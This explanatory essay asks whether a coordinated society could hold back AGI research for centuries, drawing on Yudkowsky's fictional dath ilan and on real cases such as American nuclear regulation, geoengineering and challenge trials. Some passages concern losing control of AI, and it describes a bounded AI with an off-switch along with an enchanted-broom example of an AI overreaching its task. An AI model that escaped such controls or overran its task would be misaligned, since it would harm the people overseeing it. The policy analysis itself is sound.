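# Whether a coordinated society could suppress AGI research indefinitely

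## What it would mean to suppress AGI research, and for how long

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build one. Some researchers and campaigners want to stop them for a few years, and others want to stop them permanently. Whether anyone could stop them depends partly on what the research requires and who would have to agree, but mostly on how long the research would have to stay stopped.

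A fictional society called dath ilan comes close to suppressing AGI research indefinitely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky invented this parallel Earth for an April Fool's Day post and later developed it in a series of stories. *Dath Ilan*, by Yudkowsky and Ravid, describes a billion people under a single world government, with technology no more advanced than Earth's and far better coordination. In the passages Kwa gathered in *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, dath ilan's leaders secretly slowed several technologies, apparently including computing, and kept AGI out of public discussion while a hidden project worked on making it safe.

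### What AGI is and what goes into it

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the term "AGI" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. There is still no agreed definition. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, means a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) requires a system to combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all such definitions, arguing that human thinking is not general and that a definition must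 be measurable to count as one.

This dispute is a serious problem for anyone drafting a prohibition, because people need to know when they are breaking the law, and years of research might separate an AI that matches an educated adult from one that matches the top human expert. Legislators have so far avoided the problem by regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and identifying those models by their compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run them. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the higher threshold, while ten thousand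 such chips running continuously at full speed would need about four months. The great advantage of a compute threshold is that an inspector can check it, but it measures the calculation used for a model rather than what the model can do, which is the concern.

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust repeatedly, using a mass of data, until the network scores well at some task. This requires four ingredients: chips and electricity (the compute), algorithms for making the adjustments, data, and people who know how to put these together. Anyone who wants to suppress AGI research must deny researchers at least one of the four.

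Chips are the obvious thing to control, since they are physical objects and, as Aguirre points out, only a handful of companies make the specialized kind. Algorithms are much harder to control because they are ideas, which a person can memorize or write down in a short paper. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Why a research ban that seems extreme* that no law can stop a scientist from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, but they expect research to slow a great deal once it is illegal and the police take it seriously. A research ban acts on people as much as on ideas, by scaring researchers off or leaving them without colleagues and a salary. Data gets the least attention of the four.

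The ingredients also substitute for one another, so AI can keep improving even when one of them is held fixed. Suppose a law caps the compute used in any training run, and algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same performance with less compute) halves the compute needed each year. After ten years, a legal run could achieve what would have taken about a thousand times the limit when the law passed. The yearly halving is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, but any steady rate of improvement would loosen the limit, and the authorities would have to either keep lowering it or restrict algorithms too.

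### The state of the industry, and the quarrel over it

As of December 2026, AI is a large and fast-growing business. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, describes agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, doing valuable work in software and science. According to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of Benaich's report, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by late summer. These two companies and Google lead the field. Models reach the top scores within months on tests designed to last for years, and the price of running a model to a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or nearly thirteenfold a year. The last of Benaich's nine predictions for 2027 is AGI. OpenAI's economists found that the average business user sent 3.5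 times as many weekly requests to frontier models in November as in April (Newsroom America, December 2). The US government has started to respond. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, and report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If Earth chose to hold AGI back, it would therefore be stopping an industry that already has customers, investors and employees.

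People who want to hold back AGI mainly fear that humans would lose control of it. Aguirre adds the concentration of power in a few companies or governments, the loss of most office work, easier access to weapons of mass destruction, and war between states that fear falling behind each other. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that learning to make powerful AI safe takes time, which developers in a race may not have. Others think the danger is small, or that the cures and wealth AI could bring are too valuable to delay. Carlsmith reports a 2026 calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that counts only the interests of people now alive, many of whom will die while they wait. It favours a slowdown of a few years at most, even where the initial risk is very high. Some people accept that the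 risk is real but still oppose a halt, because enforcing one could itself concentrate power, or would hand the lead to authoritarian governments. Still others fear a future without AI more than one with it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, written after a 2023 debate on the subject, Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, and the chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century without AI at more than 50 percent.

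### Four kinds of restraint

Technological restraint is a decision, by people who could pursue a technology, to delay it, limit it or leave it alone. Maas (2022), in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken*, uses the word more narrowly, to mean withholding a technology indefinitely, but surveys a wide range of cases. Some of them show why the definition should require a decision. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle, a very simple device, because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Both technologies were long delayed, but only the investors showed restraint, because they chose not to pursue a technology they knew about.

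Among real decisions, arguments about AI tend to run four things together.

- **Never starting.** The physicist Edward Teller planned nuclear weapons of ten gigatons, some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They stayed on the drawing board.
- **Delaying.** The people concerned intend to build the thing, later. An AI company that is ahead of its rivals might spend its lead on safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead".
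- **Banning what already exists.** Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era.
- **Keeping a technology from spreading.** Those who have it keep it, and everyone else goes without. Nuclear non-proliferation works this way.

Preventing a weapon from being built, banning one already in use, and stopping one from spreading make very different demands. Prevention is easier than a ban because a weapon that exists only on paper has no owners to compensate, no users who would miss it, and no proof that it works. A ban also leaves behind the knowledge of how to make the weapon. Stopping the spread is easier in one respect, since the present holders have good reason to help. But non-proliferation would count as a success if only a few states held AGI, and people who think a single uncontrolled AGI would be enough for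 disaster would consider that a failure.

AGI fits more than one of these categories. Banning it would partly be a case of never starting, since nobody would have to give up a finished AGI. But it would also mean banning something that exists, because developing AGI involves work on frontier models that businesses use every day. This weakens many encouraging precedents. Maas, who thinks people are generally too pessimistic about restraint, lists the features that seem to have helped when a state or company held back on its own: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profit along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. These are absent or weaker in AI. Revenue figures since Maas wrote have made the point about profit much stronger.

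The historical record also understates restraint in some ways and overstates it in others. Maas observes that abandoned projects end up as footnotes or leave no trace, so any list of them is probably too short. But many of the listed projects were abandoned because they were expensive or unlikely to work. Giving up a nuclear-powered aeroplane that was too expensive to fly safely is poor evidence about giving up something lucrative. The useful cases are those in which people refused a technology they wanted and could have had.

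A company that leads in AGI research can pause on its own, but the delay lasts only as long as its lead over competitors. A longer delay requires collective restraint, and every party must then worry about defection, which means breaking the shared restraint, secretly or openly, for one's own gain. Verification is how the parties check on one another.

Carlsmith offers a small model in which defection is not always the best choice, contrary to a common assumption. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligent AI first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you should rush too. But if your rival is waiting, rushing raises your own risk of death by 40 percentage points, and few benefits would justify that. Mutual racing and mutual waiting are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends largely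 on what each side expects of the other. The model assumes that both sides believe these numbers. A government that thinks the risk is nonsense will rush whatever anyone else does, and would not want an agreement in the first place.

### Years, half a century, centuries

A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or when a stated condition is met, while an indefinite ban has no expiry date. These definitions don't determine how long the restraint lasts, since an indefinite ban can collapse within a year and a pause can outlast the people who declared it. Alexander cites Matthew Barnett's observation that the moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests was supposedly temporary and became permanent. It is therefore better to sort restraint by its actual length, into a pause of some years, a ban of about fifty years, and restraint over centuries.

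During a pause of a few years, the world stays roughly as it was when the parties signed. The same factories make the chips, and many of the same politicians are in office. Critics usually object that pauses this short achieve little. The best-known request, made in a 2023 open letter, was for six months, and Alexander reports that the organizers of the debate could not find one participant willing to defend it. Carlsmith thinks a slowdown of several years is both valuable and conceivable, and estimates that waiting is worthwhile if each year reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks that seems easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades.

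Over half a century, almost everything the agreement rested on will have changed. Carlsmith doubts that a complete halt would last for several decades, because many actors could build AI unsafely, new leaders may pull their countries out, and nobody has a good way to verify that algorithmic research has stopped. Alexander reaches a similar view by considering hardware. As laptops and training methods improve, a laptop will eventually be enough to build AGI, and the authorities must then either ban laptops or give up. Even so, Alexander could imagine a total stop delaying AGI by a few decades. When forecasts pointed to AGI in about 2040, drastic limits on computing seemed able to delay it until 2070 at the latest.

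Restraining AGI research for centuries would be a different undertaking from slowing it. According to *Deconfusing Pauses*, ordinary regulation and high costs might slow AI for years or decades without any world agreement, but a permanent moratorium would need an institution with power over both states and private actors, able to keep up with methods of building AI that nobody has yet thought of. There is almost no historical precedent for this. The longest deliberate case in Maas's survey is the Tokugawa restriction on firearms, which lasted about as long as the shogunate, on islands that the same government had largely closed to foreigners.

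Suppressing AGI research *indefinitely* means suppressing it for the last of these periods, centuries with no end in view. Success over a shorter period is weak evidence that a ban could last that long. A successful five-year pause would show that rival governments can reach an agreement and that inspectors can count chips, but not that the agreement could survive ten changes of government or a laptop able to train a frontier model. Even fifty years of success would provide little evidence about what happens when the states that signed no longer exist. A small yearly chance of collapse, tolerable over a decade, also becomes a large one over several centuries. Failure over a short period is stronger evidence, since a society that cannot keep a ban for five years is unlikely to keep it for five hundred.

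By this measure, even dath ilan, the society Yudkowsky imagined, falls short, because it is only delaying AGI, though for a very long time. Its leaders imposed their controls only a few generations before the stories take place, and they have people working on how to build AGI safely.

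## How the fictional society of dath ilan holds AGI back

Yudkowsky developed dath ilan over several works, which differ in places. In the first, *My April Fools Day Confession* (2014), the narrator claims to be an average person from dath ilan who arrived on Earth in Yudkowsky's body, and whose best ideas are common knowledge back home. Some years later, Yudkowsky answered questions in the same role in *I'm from a parallel Earth with much higher coordination: AMA*. Most of the detail about the AGI policy comes from two long stories written as online role-play. *but hurting people is wrong* follows a dath ilani called Thellim. *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, which Yudkowsky wrote with an author known as lintamande, follows Keltham, a young man from dath ilan who dies in a plane crash and wakes up in a medieval country ruled by Hell.

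The 2014 narrator and Keltham are ordinary citizens who were never told the secret. They notice odd gaps in what their society talks about, and readers have to infer much of the policy from their guesses. The main exception is a scene in *but hurting people is wrong* that shows the decision being made. Yudkowsky means the world fairly seriously. He thinks most of what happens in dath ilan would happen given the premise, though the outcome depends heavily on that premise.

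### The conditions dath ilan starts from

Dath ilan's single world government, called Governance, probably matters more for holding back AGI than any other feature of the society. There is no rival state to race against, so nobody has to negotiate a treaty or send inspectors abroad. According to Yudkowsky and Ravid, the average dath ilani would score 143 on an IQ test from Earth, where only about one person in five hundred scores that high. Governance raised the average over an unknown number of generations by paying intelligent and altruistic people to have more children, though it doesn't forbid anyone from having children.

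Schools train everyone in probability, decision theory and the mathematics of cooperation. The Keepers, an order with much stricter training, hold the society's dangerous secrets and act as a counterweight to Governance. People with an alarming idea go to them first. On Earth, the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and helped start the American bomb project. His counterpart in dath ilan spoke to the Keepers before telling Governance that nuclear weapons were possible.

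The population also holds an annual festival to rehearse overthrowing the government. Keltham explains that if a tyranny ever arose, everyone would wait for an obvious moment, such as a solar eclipse, and then rise up together. This is a sensible precaution in a world with only one government, because the victims of a tyranny would have nowhere to flee. It is a much weaker check on the AGI policy, because the public doesn't know the policy exists.

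### A vote without the reasons

The decision comes a few generations before Thellim's time. The highest Keeper calls a secret meeting with the Nine Legislators, who head Governance. Shortly afterwards, with the Nine beside her, she addresses an emergency closed session of the 324 Representatives. She tells them that the universe has turned out to be more dangerous than anyone had hoped, and that Civilization must shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving. She asks for controls, slowdowns and halts on several major technologies, and for far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered allowing. She also asks for roughly a fifth of the world's smart people, present and future, to disappear into a secret project.

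The Keeper does not tell the Representatives why. She could explain her reasoning, but nobody has yet set up a way to stop the information from spreading, and telling 324 more people would noticeably increase the risk of a leak. The meetings are closed to prevent a leak at the worst time, when the leaders have recognized the danger but have not yet acted on it. An ordinary parliament would make the idea public by debating how to hide it. The Keeper never names AGI in this speech. Readers identify the danger from the other texts, and since she wants to restrain several technologies, AGI may not be her only concern.

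The Representatives will not hear the reasons for mass surveillance, so the Keeper gives them another ground for voting for it by killing herself and destroying her brain, giving up the chance of later revival that almost everyone in dath ilan has. One reader finds their response inconsistent. Yudkowsky explains in the same story that sensible people should ignore such an act, since rewarding it would fill high office with people prepared to do it, yet the Representatives take her proposal more seriously and adopt it. Another reader defends them on the grounds that they believe so firmly in the sanity of Keepers that, to them, her death could only mean the danger was real. Either way, they are voting on their trust in the Keepers, without having seen any evidence about AGI. A society without this degree of trust would fail at this first step, before it had slowed any chip production.

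### Halts, surveillance and slower chips

The halts and the silence around them cover several technologies. The 2014 narrator recalls that nobody in dath ilan talked about nanotechnology, superviruses or advanced machine intelligence, and finds this suspicious in retrospect, because the serious people there were easily imaginative enough to think of all three. Halting several technologies at once blocks more than one route to disaster, and would also make it harder for an outsider to work out which one the Keepers feared most.

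Dath ilan uses surveillance to catch defectors, because its world government has no foreign rivals but any of its billion subjects could still defect. The Keeper presents the surveillance as backing for the halts, which suggests that even she does not expect good character and schooling to be enough, although people in dath ilan cooperate much better than we do.

Dath ilan slows down chips so that anyone who has the right idea lacks a machine to run it on. The texts differ on the details. In the *Confession*, computing stalled about ten years before the narrator came to Earth, and the narrator is reasonably certain that dath ilan could have built faster chips if the serious people had thought it wise. In the question-and-answer post, progress was merely slower than Earth's. In *but hurting people is wrong*, the controls go back generations. A long slowdown that ended in a full stop would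 fit all three accounts. How long slow chips would hold back a determined researcher is a separate question.

One reader of the question-and-answer post could not see how dath ilan would keep this quiet. The reader argued that the company with the fastest computers drives the others out of business, so halting progress would require all of them to agree, and people would notice. Another reader replied that the narrator is only an average person, and that the average person on Earth has not heard of many world-changing ideas that specialists discuss out of public view. That reasonably explains why the general public would not know, but chip engineers would know that someone had shelved their best designs. They must either be in on the secret or accept an order that nobody will explain to them. In dath ilan they might well accept it, but the explanation would again be that dath ilani trust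 the people in charge.

### The missing fifth, and what children learn

People who join the secret project appear to the public to have burned out or retired. Recruiting them takes many of the people most likely to discover AGI on their own out of open research and puts them to work on making AGI safe. If "smart people" means the smartest one percent of a billion, or ten million people, the project takes in about two million of them and needs a cover story for each.

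Yudkowsky expects people on Earth to keep secrets much less well. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat from September 2021, he guesses that an idea known to 150 people at an AI company would inevitably get out, if only through conversations over a beer. Dath ilan's project could divide its secrets so that few members knew very much. Even so, two million people would know the project existed, more than ten thousand times as many as in his example.

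The Keepers also limit the supply of programmers, using prediction markets rather than a law. Dath ilan relies heavily on these markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract's price serves as a forecast. In *mad investor chaos*, Keltham recalls the idea of pushing harder to teach computer science to average children once the next generation was slightly smarter. Keepers bet that people would later vote it a bad idea, but never said what harm it would do. Keltham adds that what the Keepers bet against largely doesn't get done.

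This method is elegant because a gloomy forecast only makes teaching children to program look unwise, whereas a ban would make everyone wonder about the reason. But the bets are visible, and Keltham has noticed them. His theory, apparently mistaken, is that computer science damages the way some people think. One reader objected that Keepers who bet well on secret information will gradually give it away. Another answered that stopping AGI is the whole reason for the secret, so the Keepers should be willing to give up a little secrecy to warn people. Keltham sees a different danger, that Keepers who had somehow become corrupt could steer all of Civilization in the same way.

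Meanwhile, the schools teach much that would be useful for making AGI safe, under other names. In the question-and-answer post, Yudkowsky mentions two ideas that every dath ilani learns: orthogonality, the thesis that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, and Goodhart's Curse, the tendency of hard optimization to favor exactly the cases in which a measure of success is wrong. Officially, these lessons are about hypothetical aliens and economic breakdowns. Similarly, in the *Confession*, theorists publicly discuss agents that can modify themselves. The narrator guesses that the authorities wanted as many people as possible to check the theory their AI developers were using. Keltham's education seems to have been more restricted, since he knows none of the usual speculations about hypothetical superagents, and he eventually starts to wonder why.

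### Hiding the past

The most drastic measure is the Great Screen, which cuts dath ilan off from its own history. Earlier generations hid all the old books and mothballed all the old cities, and nobody teaches what came before. Yudkowsky and Ravid note that the Screen was not in the 2014 post. In *mad investor chaos*, it is an established part of life, but Keltham does not know its purpose. He wonders whether his world once had gods, and whether the Screen exists to stop anyone from praying to them.

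Some readers take the hints in the story to mean that dath ilan was wiping out common knowledge about AI to gain time for the secret project. People who don't know that computers once became much faster every few years will assume that computers have always improved slowly. They won't ask why the rapid progress stopped, or think that AGI could be close.

But this doesn't explain the whole Screen. In Brennan's *dark ilan*, the objection comes from Vellam, a cheese inspector who has already discovered the AGI secret and now works at the project. (The story is fan fiction, so it doesn't settle what is true in Yudkowsky's version.) A Keeper tells Vellam that the dangerous information is how fast computers improve, since the possibility of a thinking machine is easy to guess. Vellam answers that the faster computers developed, the less history anyone would need to hide. Hiding the century or two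 before the first computer should be enough, with no need to hide the invention of writing. When the Keeper mentions engineered pandemics and nanotechnology, Vellam points out that these are recent too.

Vellam also thinks self-driving cars, which run on machine learning in Brennan's version, are a much bigger hint than anything in ancient history. Yudkowsky's own dath ilan has self-driving cars too, but they travel in tunnels and may not need to be very sophisticated.

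Yudkowsky may have made the Screen so complete for narrative reasons. Yudkowsky and Ravid observe that it leaves dath ilani characters with almost no idea of what a badly coordinated society looks like, so when they land in one, the reader can watch them learn everything from experience.

### The way out

Dath ilan's leaders don't intend to do without AGI forever. The secret project, known as the Basement of the World, is working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. The pause on AGI is supposed to last until the project solves alignment, and it has no set end date.

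The Basement's researchers have also worked out in advance how to build a limited AI quickly in an emergency. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* traces this plan to *mad investor chaos*, and *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the passage, which Yudkowsky wrote. The AI would get a single task, bounded in time, space and effort, and would stop searching once it found an adequate solution. The standard illustration is an enchanted broom ordered to fill a cauldron. If nobody specifies how long the cauldron must stay full, or that 99.9 percent certainty that it is full is enough, the broom floods the workshop. The AI would also have an off-switch, as would any machine or plan it produced.

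The dath ilani have not built a limited AI system, even as a precaution, because they think people who build a bomb have no right to be surprised when it goes off. They also don't regard the limited system as the goal. One principle they discuss is that an AI should understand the purpose of its safeguards well enough to add any its makers forgot. They would leave this out of a rushed system because they think anyone who could build such an AI and trust it should be building something much closer to the real goal.

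A planned end to the ban makes the scheme more believable. The Keepers need the controls to survive only the changes of government that come before the Basement finishes, though institutions like these might not last even that long. A planned end also gives those who know the secret a reason to put up with the burdens of the ban. But it depends on alignment being solvable. If the Basement never succeeded, dath ilan's ban would become indefinite without anyone having chosen that.

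### What the 97 percent forecast means

In *mad investor chaos*, Keltham explains that only about a hundred people a year in dath ilan "die for real". Everyone else is frozen at death, in the hope that a more powerful Civilization will one day revive them. Prediction markets, in which Keepers are free to trade, put the chance of this at 97 percent. Keepers who made thirty such forecasts would expect to be wrong about once. Keltham stresses how extraordinary this number is, given that Civilization must survive, keep the bodies safe and learn how to revive them, and the frozen dead must actually come back.

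Some readers take the 97 percent probability of reviving the dead as a forecast about AGI. If dath ilan can revive the dead only with the help of an aligned AGI, then the Basement succeeds in every future in which the dead come back, so its probability of success must be at least 97 percent. Yudkowsky has confirmed in a private message that this reading is correct.

The inference is weaker than the confirmation makes it sound, because it depends entirely on the word "only". One reader pointed out that dath ilan might develop a way to revive people without AGI, while being careful never to build an unaligned one. That could account for nearly all of the 97 percent, even if the chance that anyone ever solves alignment is less than 1 percent. However, a commenter in the same discussion remarked that the human brain is so complicated that it is hard to see how anybody could be 97 percent sure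 of reviving one without counting on very strong AI. Yudkowsky's message settles what he believes about dath ilan, but the conclusion does not follow from anything Keltham says.

Other readers doubted that the market price could be very informative. Most traders have never heard of AGI, so the forecast leaves out the most important fact unless the Keepers outbid everyone else. One reader argued that the market would then be a press statement rather than a prediction market. This objection seems right but not very damaging. If ordinary traders know that the Keepers are better informed, they will mostly decline to bet against them, so the price will reflect the Keepers' opinion and be as reliable as their judgment and honesty.

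The forecast's confidence also bothered people. A thousand threats with an average probability of 0.003 percent would account for the entire 3 percent chance of failure it allowed, and some threats would be political, such as a faction that wanted permanent death as a punishment. But nobody in the discussion named a threat that looked anywhere near large enough to undermine the forecast, and the wait might be no longer than a century.

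An unaligned AGI would presumably destroy the frozen dead along with the living, so every disastrous failure of the controls, from a leak to a rogue laboratory, must fit within the 3 percent left over from the 97. Whether or not the reading about alignment is right, Yudkowsky therefore assumes that dath ilan can maintain a nearly perfect ban for as long as the Basement needs it.

That is an assumption of the story, and the story's consistency is not evidence for it. In an online exchange over the claim that *dath ilan is currently getting along pretty well without AGI*, a critic objected that nobody has ever tested this fantasy against anything, and refused to change any expectations about Earth because of it. The critic also thought that a world without advanced AI would probably be bad, with collapsing birth rates and biological dangers that might well be fatal. The first objection is hard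 to answer. Readers of the question-and-answer post similarly complained that whenever Yudkowsky explained how dath ilan had avoided some problem, he kept saying that its people were better at coordination.

### Yudkowsky on whether Earth could do the same

Yudkowsky does not offer dath ilan as a plan for Earth. In the 2021 chat, a participant asked whether Yudkowsky's grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. Yudkowsky answered that the difficulties were technical, because even a handful of major governments could not stop others from building AGI within a few months or years unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. When the participant said this sounded like a coordination failure, Yudkowsky replied that the fiction describes a world coordinated enough to shut down all progress in computing and make powerful computers only in one hidden base, "but Earth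 was never going to go down that route".

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said he knew of no way to hold back the next competitor for more than a couple of years, even in a plausible best case. Yudkowsky and Soares have since argued for making the research illegal. Their ban would be public and would need the agreement of rival governments, which dath ilan never had to obtain.

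## The view that ordinary laws and norms can stop a technology for generations

Dath ilan's ban needs a world government, a secret order and a public that will obey both without being told why. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, thinks a society could do without all three. In the group's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), he imagines telling someone in 1978 that Americans would not start and finish another nuclear reactor until 2023. In 1973 the government had projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, so the listener would have been astonished and might have guessed at a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, a regulator kept tightening its rules, nuclear power stayed at about 20 percent of electricity, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

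Heninger thinks people are mistaken to expect that a long halt to AI would end in collapse or a worldwide police state. Regulators, protesters and professions often oppose technologies that frighten people, and they sometimes succeed in stopping them.

### How rising safety rules stopped American reactors

Protesters blocked a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and their movement grew, but it never won a national ban on reactors, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead held back construction through a regulatory ratchet, a body of safety rules that tightened over time and rarely loosened. According to the nuclear case study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Rule changes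 during construction were especially damaging.

Rick Korzekwa, Heninger's colleague, explains in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* how the higher costs became self-reinforcing. Manufacturers usually get better at making a thing as they make more of it, so each doubling of the total ever built cuts the unit cost by a roughly constant fraction. If that fraction were 20 percent, ten doublings would bring the cost down to about a tenth. Reactors seem to have followed this pattern until around 1970. After that, utilities ordered fewer plants, and engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The plants therefore stayed too expensive to order, with no ban that anyone had to renew.

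Heninger puts the direct cost to the United States at about $16 billion a year. This assumes that a fifth of the roughly 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity the country uses annually would move from coal to sensibly regulated nuclear power, saving $20 per megawatt-hour. The estimate is generous, since coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022 and nuclear power would save almost nothing against natural gas. The loss of life is harder to dismiss, because replacing that much coal would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution, and replacing gas would prevent about 2,000.

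Other countries rejected nuclear power more openly. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had shut all four of their plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94 percent of voters rejected them in a 2011 referendum. Germany chose to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident, from which the Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation. These national decisions didn't stop the technology everywhere, since France gets 70 percent of its electricity from reactors, but Heninger argues that nuclear research slowed worldwide. An experimental molten-salt reactor now running in China follows an American design that engineers tested in the 1960s.

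Heninger does not know whether the American ratchet was an accident. The regulator may have had no reason to want plants built, or activists may have raised costs on purpose. If it was an accident, it gives anyone hoping to repeat it no method to follow.

The ratchet can also reverse. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes the weakening of nuclear safety regulation to provide power for AI. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* attributes the industry's revival almost entirely to AI companies' demand for electricity, and criticizes officials for using a race with China to justify discarding Cold War safety limits. American restraint lasted for decades while reactors had few rich and impatient customers. It began to weaken when the AI industry, which Heninger hopes a ratchet could restrain, became such a customer.

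### Geoengineering and deliberate infection

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering is spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger's second case study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. No country has tried it. Until 2006, scientists considered even publishing about it taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, an editor at a climate journal, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than fifty papers were appearing each year.

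Opponents of geoengineering then turned to blocking experiments. Between 2010 and the time Heninger wrote, researchers tried twice to run outdoor tests, and neither test took place. Most climate scientists opposed the technique, so funding agencies rarely funded it. Environmental groups, working with indigenous groups where they could, persuaded advisory committees and governments to refuse permission. Governments then declined to deploy an untested technique. Korzekwa points out that opponents object to geoengineering because nobody has shown it to be safe, but nobody has shown this partly because opponents block even small experiments.

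A few hundred people thus seem to have delayed a technology supposedly worth trillions, mostly without a law. But the same case shows how easily one respected scientist can break a professional taboo. The technology's value is also disputed. Kaufman (2025), in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*, reports a warning from more than 40 experts that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to have dangerous consequences. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, opposes even the research and argues that climate change has so far done only marginal harm to human societies. If either is right, the world gave up much less than Heninger thinks.

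The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for thousands of people to catch the disease by chance. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using these trials against Covid-19 cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. It attributes the failure to use them to institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve research on people. Korzekwa says that regulators like these get blamed for approving something that goes wrong but face no penalty for blocking something good. A compliance officer quoted in *United Kingdom Begins First COVID-19 Human Challenge Study* expected the boards to be very reluctant to approve such a trial without some mitigation, such as a weakened strain of the virus.

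The boards played a smaller part in what happened in 2020. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, traces each institution's decision and finds that the vaccine companies passed up challenge trials mainly because ordinary trials were quicker. The American government spent more than $18 billion on testing and manufacturing vaccines, and the virus was spreading so fast that volunteers in ordinary trials soon caught it. Pfizer and Moderna began their large trials in July and had results by November. Johnson & Johnson feared it would be too late to run an ordinary trial and paid for a strain of the virus to use in a challenge trial, but it finished the ordinary trial before the strain was ready. A British group did infect volunteers in March 2021, after estimating the risk of death for a healthy young person at 1 in 250,000.

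Others still think the world lost a lot of time. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months, saving at least 720,000 years of life. That could be true if laboratories had kept the strains and procedures ready, but IFP's *Unblocking Human Challenge Trials* says that manufacturing rules meant for mass-produced drugs make this preparation slow and expensive. So norms may have had their effect years before the pandemic, by keeping challenge trials rare. But the companies that turned them down in 2020 had very little incentive to run them, and AI Impacts' figure is a poor measure of how much ethics committees can hold back.

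### Projects that nobody finished

Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar whose definition of restraint appeared earlier, covers a much wider range of cases in a survey on Verfassungsblog. They include "death dust", a radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and OGAS, a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee cancelled. The United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit to secure its radio communications, then dropped the project. It also passed up nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several schemes for missile defence in space. French officials with conflicting interests ended the hovertrain project. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered produced no weapons. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the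 money to more practical computing. In an online comment, Maas puts the full list at about 160 candidates, many of which need further study.

Even this long list is probably incomplete, since many abandoned projects leave no trace. Maas adds that when historians find one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that its sponsors would have raced to build it if they had thought it could. This makes every decision to hold back look like an engineering judgment, but Maas argues that in some cases the sponsors were worried about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion.

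Recent evidence from AI fits the first half of this argument. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examined 91 abandoned AI systems from a collection of reported incidents. Developers had deployed 85 percent of them and had dropped only 5 percent at the proposal stage. The second figure is probably low because a system dropped that early never causes an incident to report, though it may also be that few teams give up early. Legal or regulatory concerns played a part in 38 of the 91 cases, and the system performed badly in 23.

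Some technologies cited as examples of restraint were dropped because they performed badly. Morrison (2025) offers the "AI winters", the periods from the 1970s onwards when funding for AI research collapsed, as evidence that people can stop AI. But DARPA cut its funding in the 1970s because researchers had delivered far less than they promised, and a British government report contained the same criticism. The winters, like the nuclear-powered aeroplane, are therefore poor evidence about whether people would give up something lucrative. The same is probably true of DARPA's machines that think, and may be true of the hovertrain.

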